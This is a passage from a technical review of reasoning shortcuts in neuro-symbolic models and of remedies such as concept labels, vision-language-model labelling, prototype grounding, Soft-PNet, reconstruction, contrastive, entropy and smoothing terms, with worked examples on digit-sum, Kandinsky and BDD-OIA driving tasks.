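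In such a frame the two loss terms contradict each other. To see what the weight does, suppose only one enabling concept could apply and the extractor gives it probability $p$. The action requires the concept to be present and the label says it is absent, so the loss is

$$-\log p - w \log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 1/(1+w)$. For weights of 0.1, 1 and 5, this gives probabilities of about 0.91, 0.5 and 0.17. A heavy weight makes the extractor learn the annotators' mistake, and a light one gives up some of the benefit of the correct labels. In the experiment, every version of DeepProbLog ended up predicting these concepts as absent.

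This probably explains why Marconato and colleagues, in their 2026 overview, mark concept supervision as preventing all shortcuts on the arithmetic, Kandinsky and CLEVR tasks but not on BDD-OIA. A model that never reports an enabling concept for the left also gets the left turns wrong, so strictly speaking it has not learned a reasoning shortcut there, but that does not make its concepts any more trustworthy.

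Even with correct labels, the extractor could still get some combinations of concepts wrong. The rules permit about 1.2 million combinations of the 21 concepts, and 16,000 frames can show at most 1.4% of them. Dense labels determine the extractor's output for the combinations that occur in training, but its output for the rest depends on how well the network generalises.

### Labels from vision-language models

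Labelling 16,000 frames with 21 concepts each takes 336,000 yes-or-no judgements, or about 187 hours at two seconds per judgement. A vision-language model can supply labels with less human work. It has learned from images paired with text, so it can check an image for a concept described in words.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to obtain such labels. CLIP can turn the image and a phrase such as "a pedestrian on the road" into vectors and score their similarity. An object detector that accepts free text, such as Grounding DINO, can search for the phrase and draw a box around what it finds. Or a developer can ask a chat-style model whether the image contains a pedestrian. The similarity score is a number rather than a yes or no, so it needs either a cut-off or an extractor that learns to predict the score itself. A developer can use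 the detector's boxes to discard doubtful detections.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared three concept bottleneck designs that learn from machine labels, on three datasets that also had expert labels. All the designs used the experts' list of concepts, so a badly chosen vocabulary could not explain poor results. The machine labels could still differ considerably from the experts', depending on the task. In many cases the models gave correct answers from low-quality concepts, so the accuracy of the answers was not evidence that the labels were good.

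Accuracy was measured with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it. This measure also works for rare concepts. Accurate concepts were not reliably good in other respects. For example, a score for "young" might also carry information about something else in the picture that helps to predict the answer.

Unlike these models, a neuro-symbolic predictor has fixed rules that can expose some of the bad labels. Suppose a vision-language model misses the pedestrian in 20% of the frames that show a pedestrian and no red light, and nothing distinguishes those frames from the rest. For an extractor trained only on these labels, the best probability for "pedestrian" is 0.8. If it also trains on the answer "stop", weighting the two losses equally, the best probability rises to 0.9, because the rules require a hazard for "stop".

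The rules don't help in this way if the model labels pedestrians at crossings as red lights, perhaps because the two often appear together. The wrong label also implies "stop", so an extractor that copies it minimises both loss terms and learns the shortcut that the labels were meant to prevent.

A developer can use this difference before training by applying the rules to the machine labels and comparing the results with the recorded answers. If the rules and the recorded answer are right, a mismatch means that at least one label is wrong. The check misses label errors that don't change the answer, so a person should still inspect a sample of the frames that pass.

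Labelling errors also spread when the task needs few labels. In the toy task, one label is so valuable because the sum links the digits, but if someone labels the 4 as a 9, the same link forces the network to read the 5 as a 0.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) had a multimodal model label 25 bird photographs for each concept, either from the name alone or after being shown 25 positive examples. The examples generally improved the labels, but the model may pick up the wrong feature if some examples don't show the concept. The human labels in the dataset, CUB, are very noisy, so the measured accuracy is a rough guide at best.

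### Combining machine and expert labels

A more promising use of a vision-language model may be to spread a small number of expert labels to similar images. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models can be wrong about individual images and still place similar images close together. The paper's method, VH-CBM, works in three steps.

1. The vision-language model converts every training image into a vector.
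2. Experts label the concepts in a small subset. For each concept, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that predicts from nearby examples and reports its uncertainty) learns from these labels.
3. A linear layer learns to predict the answers from the concept scores on the whole training set.

The similarity between two images with vectors $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}'\|^2 / 2\rho^2\big),$$

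where training sets the length $\rho$. At a distance of $\rho$ it has fallen to 61% of its maximum, and at $3\rho$ to about 1%. An expert label therefore has a strong influence on close neighbours and almost none on distant images, where the model should report that it is unsure.

On four datasets, VH-CBM predicted concepts more accurately than models that relied on the vision-language model's labels, even when experts labelled only 1% of the data, which would be 160 frames in a dataset the size of BDD-OIA. Its confidence in the concepts was also better calibrated, and its accuracy kept rising as experts added labels. But VH-CBM learns its final layer instead of using given rules, so these results don't show how well it would work on a task that allows many shortcuts. It would also work poorly wherever the vision-language model places two concepts close together.

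### What partial labels can guarantee

If the budget doesn't cover all the concepts, labelling one concept in every training frame still gives a guarantee about that concept. If annotators mark only pedestrians in the driving task with two concepts, an unrestricted extractor is left with the same 4 readings as when the ambulance's answers were added, and all 4 identify pedestrians correctly. On BDD-OIA, labelling one concept would take 16,000 judgements, compared with 336,000 for all of them.

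The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, the model fits them, and the combinations in the frames occurred in training. It doesn't cover the unlabelled concepts unless the rules or the architecture link them to the labelled one. A developer can check for such links in advance by adding the labels as constraints and using a solver to search for a second reading of the concepts.

Labelling all the concepts in a random sample of frames gives a weaker guarantee, because the sample may miss rare combinations. If a combination occurs in 0.5% of frames, a random sample of 160 frames has about a 45% chance of containing none of them. An unrestricted extractor could then misclassify that combination without penalty, so it matters which frames the annotators label as well as how many.

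## Anchoring each concept with a few labelled examples

Labelling one image of a pedestrian helps little if the network can memorise that image and classify every other pedestrian as a red light. Prototype-based grounding extends the label to similar images. The network turns each image into an embedding vector and classifies the image by that vector's distance to the embeddings of a few labelled examples. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) combines this kind of classifier with DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks.

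### From labelled images to concept probabilities

In the version of the driving task where each cropped object is a pedestrian, a red light or something harmless, someone labels at least one crop of each kind. Training then repeats four steps.

1. For each concept value $c$, draw a random sample $\hat{S}_c$ of its labelled images and average their embeddings. The average is the prototype of that value:

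$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_c = \frac{1}{|\hat{S}_c|} \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in \hat{S}_c} f(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $f$ is the network that produces the embeddings.

2. Embed any other image as $\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{x})$ and turn its squared distances to the prototypes into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(-\|\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_c\|^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\|\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{c'}\|^2)}.$$

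3. Compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$, the average of $-\log p(c \mid \mathbf{x})$ over the labelled images that step 1 left out.
4. Apply the rules to the concept probabilities of the training examples that have only answers, which gives the usual loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rules}}$. Update the network to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rules}}$.

Suppose the prototypes are at (0, 0) for pedestrians, (2, 0) for red lights and (0, 3) for harmless objects, and a new crop is at (0.5, 0). Its squared distances to them are 0.25, 2.25 and 9.25, which gives a probability of 0.88 for pedestrian and 0.12 for red light.

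If a concept value has only one labelled image, step 3 cannot be done unless the developer makes altered copies of it, for example by rotating or shifting it. Each group of mutually exclusive values, such as the colours, gets its own network and prototypes. A yes-or-no concept has one prototype for "present" and one for "absent".

A value can also have no labelled image, as long as two other values in its group each have one. The method then places the missing prototype at the average of the known ones plus random noise. It scales the noise so that, with 99% probability, the new prototype is no farther from that average than the farthest known prototype.

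### How the rules and the prototypes interact

Andolfi and Giunchiglia derive how the loss on the answers moves an embedding. Writing $y_c$ for $p(c \mid \mathbf{x})$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{z}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{rules}} = 2 \sum_c \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rules}}}{\partial y_c}\, y_c\, (\boldsymbol{\mu}_c - \bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}), \qquad \bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}} = \sum_{c'} y_{c'} \boldsymbol{\mu}_{c'}.$$

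The factor $y_c$ gives nearby prototypes more influence. Take a frame labelled "stop" that contains a single crop. Under probabilistic logic the loss is $-\log(y_{\text{ped}} + y_{\text{red}})$, and gradient descent moves the embedding in the direction

$$\frac{y_{\text{ped}}\, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{ped}} + y_{\text{red}}\, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{red}}}{y_{\text{ped}} + y_{\text{red}}} - \bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}.$$

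The rules amplify whatever resemblance a crop's embedding already has to the labelled examples. If the current probabilities are 0.4 for a pedestrian, 0.1 for a red light and 0.5 for a harmless object, the first term is 80% pedestrian and 20% red light, so the label "stop" pulls the embedding mainly towards the pedestrian prototype. But if the embedding starts closer to the red light prototype, the same label pulls it mainly towards that one, even if the crop shows a pedestrian.

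This gradient has the same form as that of an ordinary softmax layer, although Andolfi and Giunchiglia present it as an advantage over standard networks. Expanding the squared distance shows that the prototype classifier is a softmax layer with weights $2\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ and bias $-\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_c\|^2$. It differs from an ordinary one in how the weights are set. Ordinary training can turn the "pedestrian" weights into a detector for red lights, whereas the "pedestrian" prototype is always the average embedding of labelled pedestrians. To swap the two concepts, the network would have to embed unlabelled pedestrians near labelled red lights.

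### What one example per concept guarantees

The guarantee rests on a clustering assumption. All images with the same concept value must lie nearest to the same prototype, and images with different values nearest to different prototypes. The assumption allows the nearest prototype to be the wrong one. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also assume that each input determines its concepts and that each combination of concepts determines one answer. Their theorem then says that the shortcut count keeps only the remappings that satisfy, for every combination $\mathbf{g}$ in the training data,

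$$\beta^*(\alpha(\mathbf{g})) = \beta^*(\mathbf{g}) \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha_i(\mathbf{g}) = g_i \;\text{ whenever the value } g_i \text{ has a labelled example}.$$

(This is the evident meaning, because the printed formula would require a concept to equal all its labelled values at once.) The count is the same as if every training image of those values had a label. With one labelled example of each value, the count is zero. For MNAdd-EvenOdd, whose training set has 6,720 pairs of digits, ten labels would reduce the count as much as labelling all 13,440 images.

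If the network reads the labelled 4 correctly, the nearest prototype to that image is the one for 4. By assumption, that prototype is also the nearest one to every other image of a 4, so the network reads those correctly too.

The clustering assumption excludes 34 of the 35 shortcuts in MNAdd-EvenOdd without any labels, because each of them gives two different digits the same value. The remaining shortcut adds five to every digit and wraps round after 9, so that 0 becomes 5 and 6 becomes 1. A single labelled digit would eliminate it. The other nine labels matter because they help training to form the clusters that the theorem assumes.

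The assumption as formally stated is also too weak for the theorem, because it lets the nearest prototype depend on the whole combination of concepts. In the two-concept driving task, one labelled frame with both a pedestrian and a red light and one with neither cover every value of each concept. An extractor can classify both frames correctly and still swap the two concepts whenever only one hazard is present. The theorem requires the stronger condition above, that a pedestrian lies nearest to the same prototype whatever else is in the picture. Andolfi and Giunchiglia argue that using a separate network for each concept ensures this, but a pedestrian network that receives the whole frame can still use the red light as evidence.

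Visually varied concepts can violate the assumption even with perfect crops. Suppose that, along one direction of the embedding, daytime pedestrians lie at 0, night-time pedestrians at 6 and red lights at 8. If the only labelled pedestrian is a daytime one, a night-time pedestrian is at squared distance 36 from the pedestrian prototype and 4 from the red-light prototype, so the network classifies it as a red light with near certainty. The answer is still "stop", so the rules do not correct the mistake.

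Labelling a night-time pedestrian as well moves the pedestrian prototype to 3, where there are no pedestrians. The squared distance from a night-time pedestrian is then 9 to the pedestrian prototype and 4 to the red-light prototype, so the network still classifies it as a red light. The loss on labelled images can bring the two groups of pedestrians together only if both groups include labelled examples and the network is flexible enough to move them. A developer should therefore choose examples that cover the main ways a concept can look, and check the result on labelled images from outside the training set.

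### Results on digits and coloured shapes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one random image of each digit for MNAdd-EvenOdd, and one example of each of the nine combinations of shape and colour for Kand-Logic. They compared prototypes with two baselines, training on answers alone and pretraining an ordinary extractor on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies of each. The table shows concept F1, averaged over ten runs.

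| Task | Design | Answers only | Pretraining on labelled images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Network | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic | Semantic Loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Network | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

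On MNAdd-EvenOdd, the gain was very large and concept collapse fell to zero. Pretraining is a fairly weak comparison, though, because the network can lose what it learned from the labels once it starts training on answers. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tried baselines that kept training on the labelled images. The best of these scored 0.81 with DeepProbLog, 0.94 with the Semantic Loss and 0.64 with the Logic Tensor Network. Prototypes still scored higher, but their networks also had a different architecture from the baselines, which may explain some of the difference.

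The rise from 0.25 to 0.94 on Kand-Logic is less impressive than it looks because the baseline, DeepProbLog without concept labels, failed to train. Its answer accuracy of 0.50 and answer F1 of 0.33 are what a model would score by always giving the same answer on a balanced test set, so its poor concepts don't count as a reasoning shortcut. Pretraining is a more informative comparison. With separate networks for shape and colour, it came within 0.03 of prototypes for every design, but with DeepProbLog and a shared network it reached only 0.58.

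Compared with pretraining and separate networks, prototypes raised answer F1 on Kand-Logic from 0.80 to 0.99 for DeepProbLog, from 0.76 to 0.88 for the Semantic Loss and from 0.74 to 0.78 for the Logic Tensor Network.

DeepProbLog's concept F1 on Kand-Logic fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept value had no labelled examples, and to 0.42 when two had none. A value without examples gets a prototype at a random position between the known ones, which is a poor substitute for even one labelled image.

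### Why prototypes struggle with driving scenes

For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia used 126 frames labelled with all 21 concepts, which amounts to 2,646 yes-or-no judgements. Labelling all 16,080 training frames this way would require 337,680. All the models in the table are versions of DeepProbLog with a separate network for each concept.

| Training | F1, concepts | Accuracy, concepts | Collapse | F1, actions | Accuracy, actions |
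|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Pretraining on the 126 frames | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Actions and the 126 frames together | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Prototypes | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Prototypes doubled the concept F1, but 0.16 is still very poor and the actions became considerably worse. The standard deviations of the concept scores were between 0.13 and 0.17, so ten runs can't establish a difference of 0.08 with any confidence. (The baseline's 0.08 is also far below the 39.4 out of 100 in the 2023 experiment with DeepProbLog, so the two sets of scores are evidently not comparable.)

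The lower collapse means the model used more of the available values, but it often used them wrongly. The average concept is present in about 12% of training frames, so always predicting "absent" would be right about 88% of the time, while the prototype model was right 60% of the time. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues report that prototypes prevent all shortcuts on arithmetic, Kandinsky and CLEVR tasks, but not on BDD-OIA.

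The dataset's labels explain part of the failure. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames with pedestrians crossing the road. The annotators marked "pedestrian" in only one of them, because in the other the car was stopping for a red light. The label therefore means something like "a pedestrian is the reason for stopping", so two frames with similar pedestrians can have different labels. In another frame, the annotators marked a rider who had already moved away, which is clear only from earlier frames. An embedding of a single frame can't reliably place such examples in the right cluster.

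The value "absent" is also hard to represent with a prototype. Frames without a pedestrian may show empty motorways, junctions or queues of cars, and their average embedding may not resemble any of these. Some concepts have positive labels in fewer than 1% of frames, so the labelled set contains few examples for building a "present" prototype.

The driving model also depends on an embedding that others trained. Like the models in the 2023 experiments, it receives only 2,048 numbers per frame. If these numbers don't distinguish a left-turn signal from an ordinary green light, no prototype built on them can. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also had to shrink their own embedding for this task, because larger ones overfitted. Before training, a developer can test a pretrained embedding with little effort by checking whether labelled images lie closer to others with the same concept value than to the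 rest.

### Replacing the loss on the rules with a list of solutions

Prototypes still need a differentiable loss that expresses the rules, and developers have to derive this loss for each task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) proposes Soft-PNet, which replaces the loss with a list of concept combinations that a solver or generator prepares in advance.

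For each training example, Soft-PNet keeps up to $K$ combinations that imply the correct answer and that the prototypes rate as most likely. It weights combination $\mathbf{c}^{(j)}$ by

$$w_j = \frac{p(\mathbf{c}^{(j)} \mid \mathbf{x})^{1/\gamma}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} p(\mathbf{c}^{(l)} \mid \mathbf{x})^{1/\gamma}},$$

where the temperature $\gamma$ falls during training, so that the best combination gains weight. Adding up the weights of all the combinations that contain a given value gives a target probability for that value. The network then trains to match these targets, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, and to classify the labelled images.

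Suppose the images show a 4 and a 6, with the answer 10, and the prototypes give (4, 6), (9, 1) and (3, 7) probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. If these are the only candidates and $\gamma = 1$, their weights are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. The target for the first image therefore assigns probability 0.67 to the digit 4. At $\gamma = 0.5$, that probability rises to 0.88.

Whenever the example comes up again, Soft-PNet proposes a different valid combination for each candidate. It always accepts a more likely combination, and accepts a less likely one with a probability equal to the ratio of its likelihood to the current candidate's, raised to the power $1/\gamma$. This is a Metropolis walk, a standard way to explore a large set by random steps. The list of candidates doesn't have to contain every solution, which makes the method usable on Kand-Logic.

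Galván-López and colleagues compared Soft-PNet with prototypes trained on the Semantic Loss and with an earlier method that searches the solutions without prototypes or concept labels. In Visual Sudoku, the task is to decide whether a 4 × 4 board of handwritten digits is valid. The table shows average percentage accuracy over ten runs.

| Task | What the model predicts | Search without prototypes | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | Soft-PNet |
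|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | digits | 27.3 | 85.4 | 96.4 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | sums of one even and one odd digit | 5.1 | 73.8 | 93.0 |
| Visual Sudoku | digits | 31.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Visual Sudoku | valid or invalid board | 75.8 | 91.2 | 89.8 |
| Kand-Logic | shapes and colours | not applicable | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Kand-Logic | whether there is a pattern | not applicable | 83.8 | 81.6 |

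The clearest gain over plain prototypes is in training speed. Time per epoch fell by about half on Visual Sudoku and by about 15% on the other two tasks. Accuracy improved only on MNAdd-EvenOdd, and that improvement is uncertain because the digit accuracy of plain prototypes had a standard deviation of 17 points, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for the same combination of methods. The different pairs in the new test set shouldn't explain much of the gap, since the network processes each digit separately. The choice of labelled images or implementation details may explain it.

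The variation between runs probably understates the risk of choosing a bad example. For MNAdd-EvenOdd, Galván-López and colleagues labelled the first image of each digit in the training data, so all ten runs seem to have used the same ten images. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the results would change if the labelled 7, for example, were an unusual one.

In an ablation on Visual Sudoku, scoring the candidates without prototypes lowered digit accuracy from 98.6% to 90.0%, and keeping only one candidate per board lowered it to 73.0%. The paper describes the loss of the prototypes as the most damaging change, but accuracy fell further with a single candidate. A model without concept labels would average only about 25%, because Sudoku's rules are the same under all 24 ways of relabelling four digits. To reach 90.0% without prototypes in the scoring, the labelled images must still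 have influenced training in some other way, probably through the loss that shapes the embedding.

The quality of the list limits the method. There are only 288 valid 4 × 4 boards, but more than four billion invalid ones. Soft-PNet produces candidates for invalid boards by changing one digit of a valid board so that it repeats another, which is also how the dataset's invalid boards were made. A developer who doesn't know how errors arise would find it harder to produce a representative list.

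Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA to future work. Its 21 concepts have about 2.1 million combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all against the rules. But Soft-PNet would still rank the valid combinations by distance to the prototypes, so the problems with the labels and the embedding would remain.

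## Training without concept labels: reconstruction, contrast, entropy, smoothing and abduction

Prototypes need at least one labelled image for most concept values. Reconstruction, contrastive learning, entropy maximisation, smoothing and abduction need none in their basic forms, which makes them easier to try. They can penalise a model that merges concepts or is too confident. But none of them determines what a concept's name means, so a model that only swaps two names usually scores as well as the intended one.

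### Rebuilding the input from the concepts

Reconstruction adds a decoder, a second network that takes the predicted concepts and tries to redraw the input. A digit's value doesn't determine its slant or thickness, so the extractor also outputs style variables $\mathbf{z}$ that carry this information to the decoder. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) \;-\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{z})\sim p(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{x})}\big[\log p_\psi(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{c},\mathbf{z})\big],$$

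where $p_\psi(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{c},\mathbf{z})$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the original input and $w$ is a weight.

In the toy task with the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, one shortcut gave both the 2 and the 5 the value 4. A decoder that receives a 4 cannot determine which of the two digits to draw. If they are equally common, it minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of one half, and the loss is then −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 on every such image. Giving each digit its own value avoids this loss, because the decoder can learn which shape belongs to each value.

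Of the 60 readings of the toy task, 24 merge two digits. Reconstruction rules these out, leaving 36 readings, the intended one and 35 shortcuts. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues give one of these shortcuts, which maps 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6.

| Images | Predicted digits | Sum | What the decoder learns to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 3 and 6 | 9 | a 4 for the value 3, a 5 for the value 6 |
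| 3 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 5 | a 3 for the value 1, a 2 for the value 4 |

Both sums are right and the decoder can rebuild every image, so the loss is as low as for the intended reading.

The figure of 36 holds only if the decoder redraws each image from that image's own digit value. A decoder that receives both values can use one to interpret the other. For example, suppose the reading that merges 2 and 5 reads both as 4, and also reads 4 as 5 and 3 as 1. The predicted pair (5, 4) then always stands for images of a 4 and a 5, and (1, 4) for images of a 3 and a 2. The decoder can rebuild both pairs perfectly, and all 60 readings remain possible. To get the benefit, a developer has to process objects separately in both the extractor and the decoder.

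Reconstruction can also fail if the style variables carry the digit's identity, because the decoder can then reconstruct the input without using the concepts. The reconstruction theorem in Marconato and colleagues' 2023 analysis assumes that both networks keep content and style separate, but the training loss doesn't enforce this.

Marconato and colleagues, in their short 2023 paper, count the possible readings for an extractor that takes in the whole input. With complete data, perfect reconstruction requires the $|S_{\mathbf{y}}|$ combinations that imply an answer $\mathbf{y}$ to map to different combinations, so the number of readings falls from $\prod_{\mathbf{y}} |S_{\mathbf{y}}|^{|S_{\mathbf{y}}|}$ to $\prod_{\mathbf{y}} |S_{\mathbf{y}}|!$.

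| Task | Readings, answers only | Readings, with perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Driving rule, two concepts | 27 | 6 |
| Driving rule, green light included | 186,624 | 1,440 |
| Parity of three bits | 65,536 | 576 |

In the driving task, this removes the extractor that reports a red light for either hazard, but not the one that swaps the two hazards. On parity, a network trained with the reconstruction term still learned a shortcut that both gave the right answers and rebuilt the input.

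Reconstruction can also reduce the number of concept labels needed. If annotators label all but one of the combinations that share an answer, only one value is left for the last combination. With the two-concept driving rule, they then need to label only two hazard combinations instead of three.

The main drawback is the decoder, which makes the model larger and harder to train. The method breaks down on real road scenes because most of a dashcam frame shows buildings, sky and road surface, which no concept describes, so the style variables have to encode nearly all of the image. A pedestrian 50 pixels wide and 120 pixels tall covers about 0.65% of a 1,280 by 720 pixel frame. A decoder that replaces the pedestrian with road adds very little reconstruction error, and one that reconstructs the pedestrian from the style variables adds none, even if the concept is wrong. Marconato and colleagues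 point out that isolating the pedestrian from the background would take bounding boxes or segmentation masks, which brings back the annotation costs and detector errors of separate processing.

### Comparing altered copies of an image

Contrastive learning can discourage merging without a decoder. Training makes two altered copies of each image, for example by shifting or slightly rotating it. It then rewards the extractor for giving the two copies similar concept predictions and for giving other images in the batch different ones. A standard loss for this is InfoNCE, which for image $i$ is

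$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{p}'_i)/\tau)}{\exp(s(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{p}'_i)/\tau) + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp(s(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{p}_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\mathbf{p}'_i$ are the predictions for the two copies, $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature.

Suppose the similarity is 1 when the extractor reads two images as the same digit and 0 when it reads them as different digits. With $\tau = 0.5$ and a single other image in the batch, the loss is 0.13 if the extractor reads that image as a different digit and 0.69 if it reads it as the same one. Merging the 2 and the 5 therefore raises the loss. The surviving reading in the table above merges no digits, so its contrastive loss equals that of the intended reading.

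This resembles the effect of reconstruction, but nobody has proved that the method reduces the shortcut count. The overview also lists no evaluation of it on arithmetic, Kandinsky, CLEVR or driving tasks.

The loss can wrongly separate images that share a concept. In a batch of 64 digit images, about six of the other 63 will show the same digit as a given image, and the loss pushes the extractor to give them different outputs. This happens far more often with yes-or-no concepts. Most frames contain no pedestrian, so most pairs of frames should get the same value for that concept.

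Contrastive learning is easier to implement and optimise than reconstruction, but the developer has to choose alterations that leave the concepts unchanged. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it look like a 9. Mirroring a dashcam frame swaps the left and right lanes, cropping it can remove a pedestrian, and changing its colours can change the signal a traffic light shows. In each case the loss trains the extractor to treat different concepts as the same.

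### Spreading predictions over a batch

Entropy maximisation requires neither a decoder nor altered images. It averages the extractor's predictions over a batch and rewards the extractor for using all the values of each concept equally often. Marconato and colleagues add the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_H = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(\bar{p}_i),$$

where $\bar{p}_i$ is the average prediction for concept $i$ and $H$ is its Shannon entropy, scaled so that a uniform distribution scores 1. The extractor can still be confident about each image, because only the average has to be spread out.

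If the four digits in the toy task are equally common, a reading that keeps them distinct has an entropy of log 4 / log 10 ≈ 0.60 and a loss of 0.40. Merging the 2 and the 5 raises the loss to 0.55. But all 36 readings without merged digits have the same loss, so the term does not help select one of them. It also rewards the extractor for predicting the six digits that never occur.

When some concepts are more common than others, the entropy term can even favour a shortcut over the intended reading. Take 100 frames, of which 50 show no hazard, 45 show only a red light and 5 show only a pedestrian. A correct extractor predicts a red light in 45% of frames and a pedestrian in 5%, which gives an entropy loss of 0.36. An extractor that predicts both hazards in every "stop" frame predicts each concept in half the frames, so its entropy loss is 0, and every answer is still right.

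Measuring the entropy of whole combinations, which the overview also describes, penalises this merge. The correct extractor scores 1.23 bits, and the one that always reports both hazards scores 1.00. But an extractor that spreads the "stop" frames evenly over the three hazard combinations, regardless of what the frames show, scores higher than both, at 1.79. The term is better suited to digits, where every value is about equally common, than to rare events on the road.

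### What the added terms achieved in training

Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction and entropy on MNAdd-EvenOdd, alone and together with labels for the digits 4 and 9. All the models processed each digit separately. The table shows F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over ten runs, with the score for answers before the slash and the score for concepts after it.

| Terms added to the training loss | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Network |
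|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| reconstruction and two labelled digits | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| entropy and two labelled digits | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
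| all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without labels, neither term gave DeepProbLog or the Semantic Loss usable concepts, probably because of a shortcut that adds five to every digit and wraps round after 9. It is the only shortcut in this task that keeps all ten digits distinct. It uses all ten values equally but misreads every digit. With entropy alone, DeepProbLog scored 98.1 on the answers and 0.1 on the concepts, which is what this shortcut would produce.

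A few labels can decide between two readings, and adding the entropy term to them worked well for DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network. The labels for 4 and 9 were already enough in theory to exclude every shortcut, so the entropy term seems to have helped mainly by getting training to the right solution. But for the Semantic Loss, adding entropy to reconstruction and labels lowered the concept score from 61.5 to 47.2, although both scores varied by 8 to 10 points between runs.

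The extra terms can also make the model's answers worse. Reconstruction lowered the Logic Tensor Network's answer score from 98.1 to 76.3. The overview nevertheless marks reconstruction as preventing all shortcuts on arithmetic tasks, which is hard to reconcile with these results or with the overview's own example of a shortcut that reconstruction does not prevent.

On BDD-OIA, the researchers added only the entropy term, which raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 and its action score from 71.4 to 72.1, and reduced the standard deviation of the concept score from 6.2 to 0.3. The gain is worthwhile because the term requires almost no extra resources. But for some actions, the model still predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. When the model also had concept labels for every frame, the term raised the concept score only from 60.5 to 61.7.

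### Limiting the extractor's confidence

Smoothing stops the extractor from putting nearly all its probability on one combination of concepts. One way to do this is to penalise large activations $\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})$, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) + w\,\|\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})\|^2.$$

Another method is to divide the activations by a fixed temperature. For a yes-or-no concept, an activation of 4.6 gives a probability of 0.99, and dividing the activation by 4 lowers the probability to 0.76.

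This excludes deterministic shortcuts, because they need a probability of 1, but mixed shortcuts can survive. For images of a 4 and a 5, an extractor whose two predictions can depend on each other might put half its probability on (3, 6) and half on (6, 3). Both pairs are wrong but add up to 9, so the sum is right with probability 1 even though no pair has a probability above 0.5.

Yang and colleagues analyse a stricter form of smoothing, which requires the most likely combination to be at most $\eta$ times as likely as the least likely one. Every combination then has nonzero probability, including those that imply a wrong answer, so no extractor can fit the answers perfectly.

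Under this condition, the correct reading does not give the answer the highest probability. For the driving rule with two concepts, a frame with only a pedestrian, and $\eta = 9$, an extractor can give the true combination a probability of at most 9/12, with 1/12 for each of the other three. "Stop" then has a probability of 11/12 ≈ 0.92. If the extractor instead gives all three hazard combinations 9/28 each, "stop" has a probability of 27/28 ≈ 0.96. Training on the answer therefore favours an extractor that does not distinguish the hazards.

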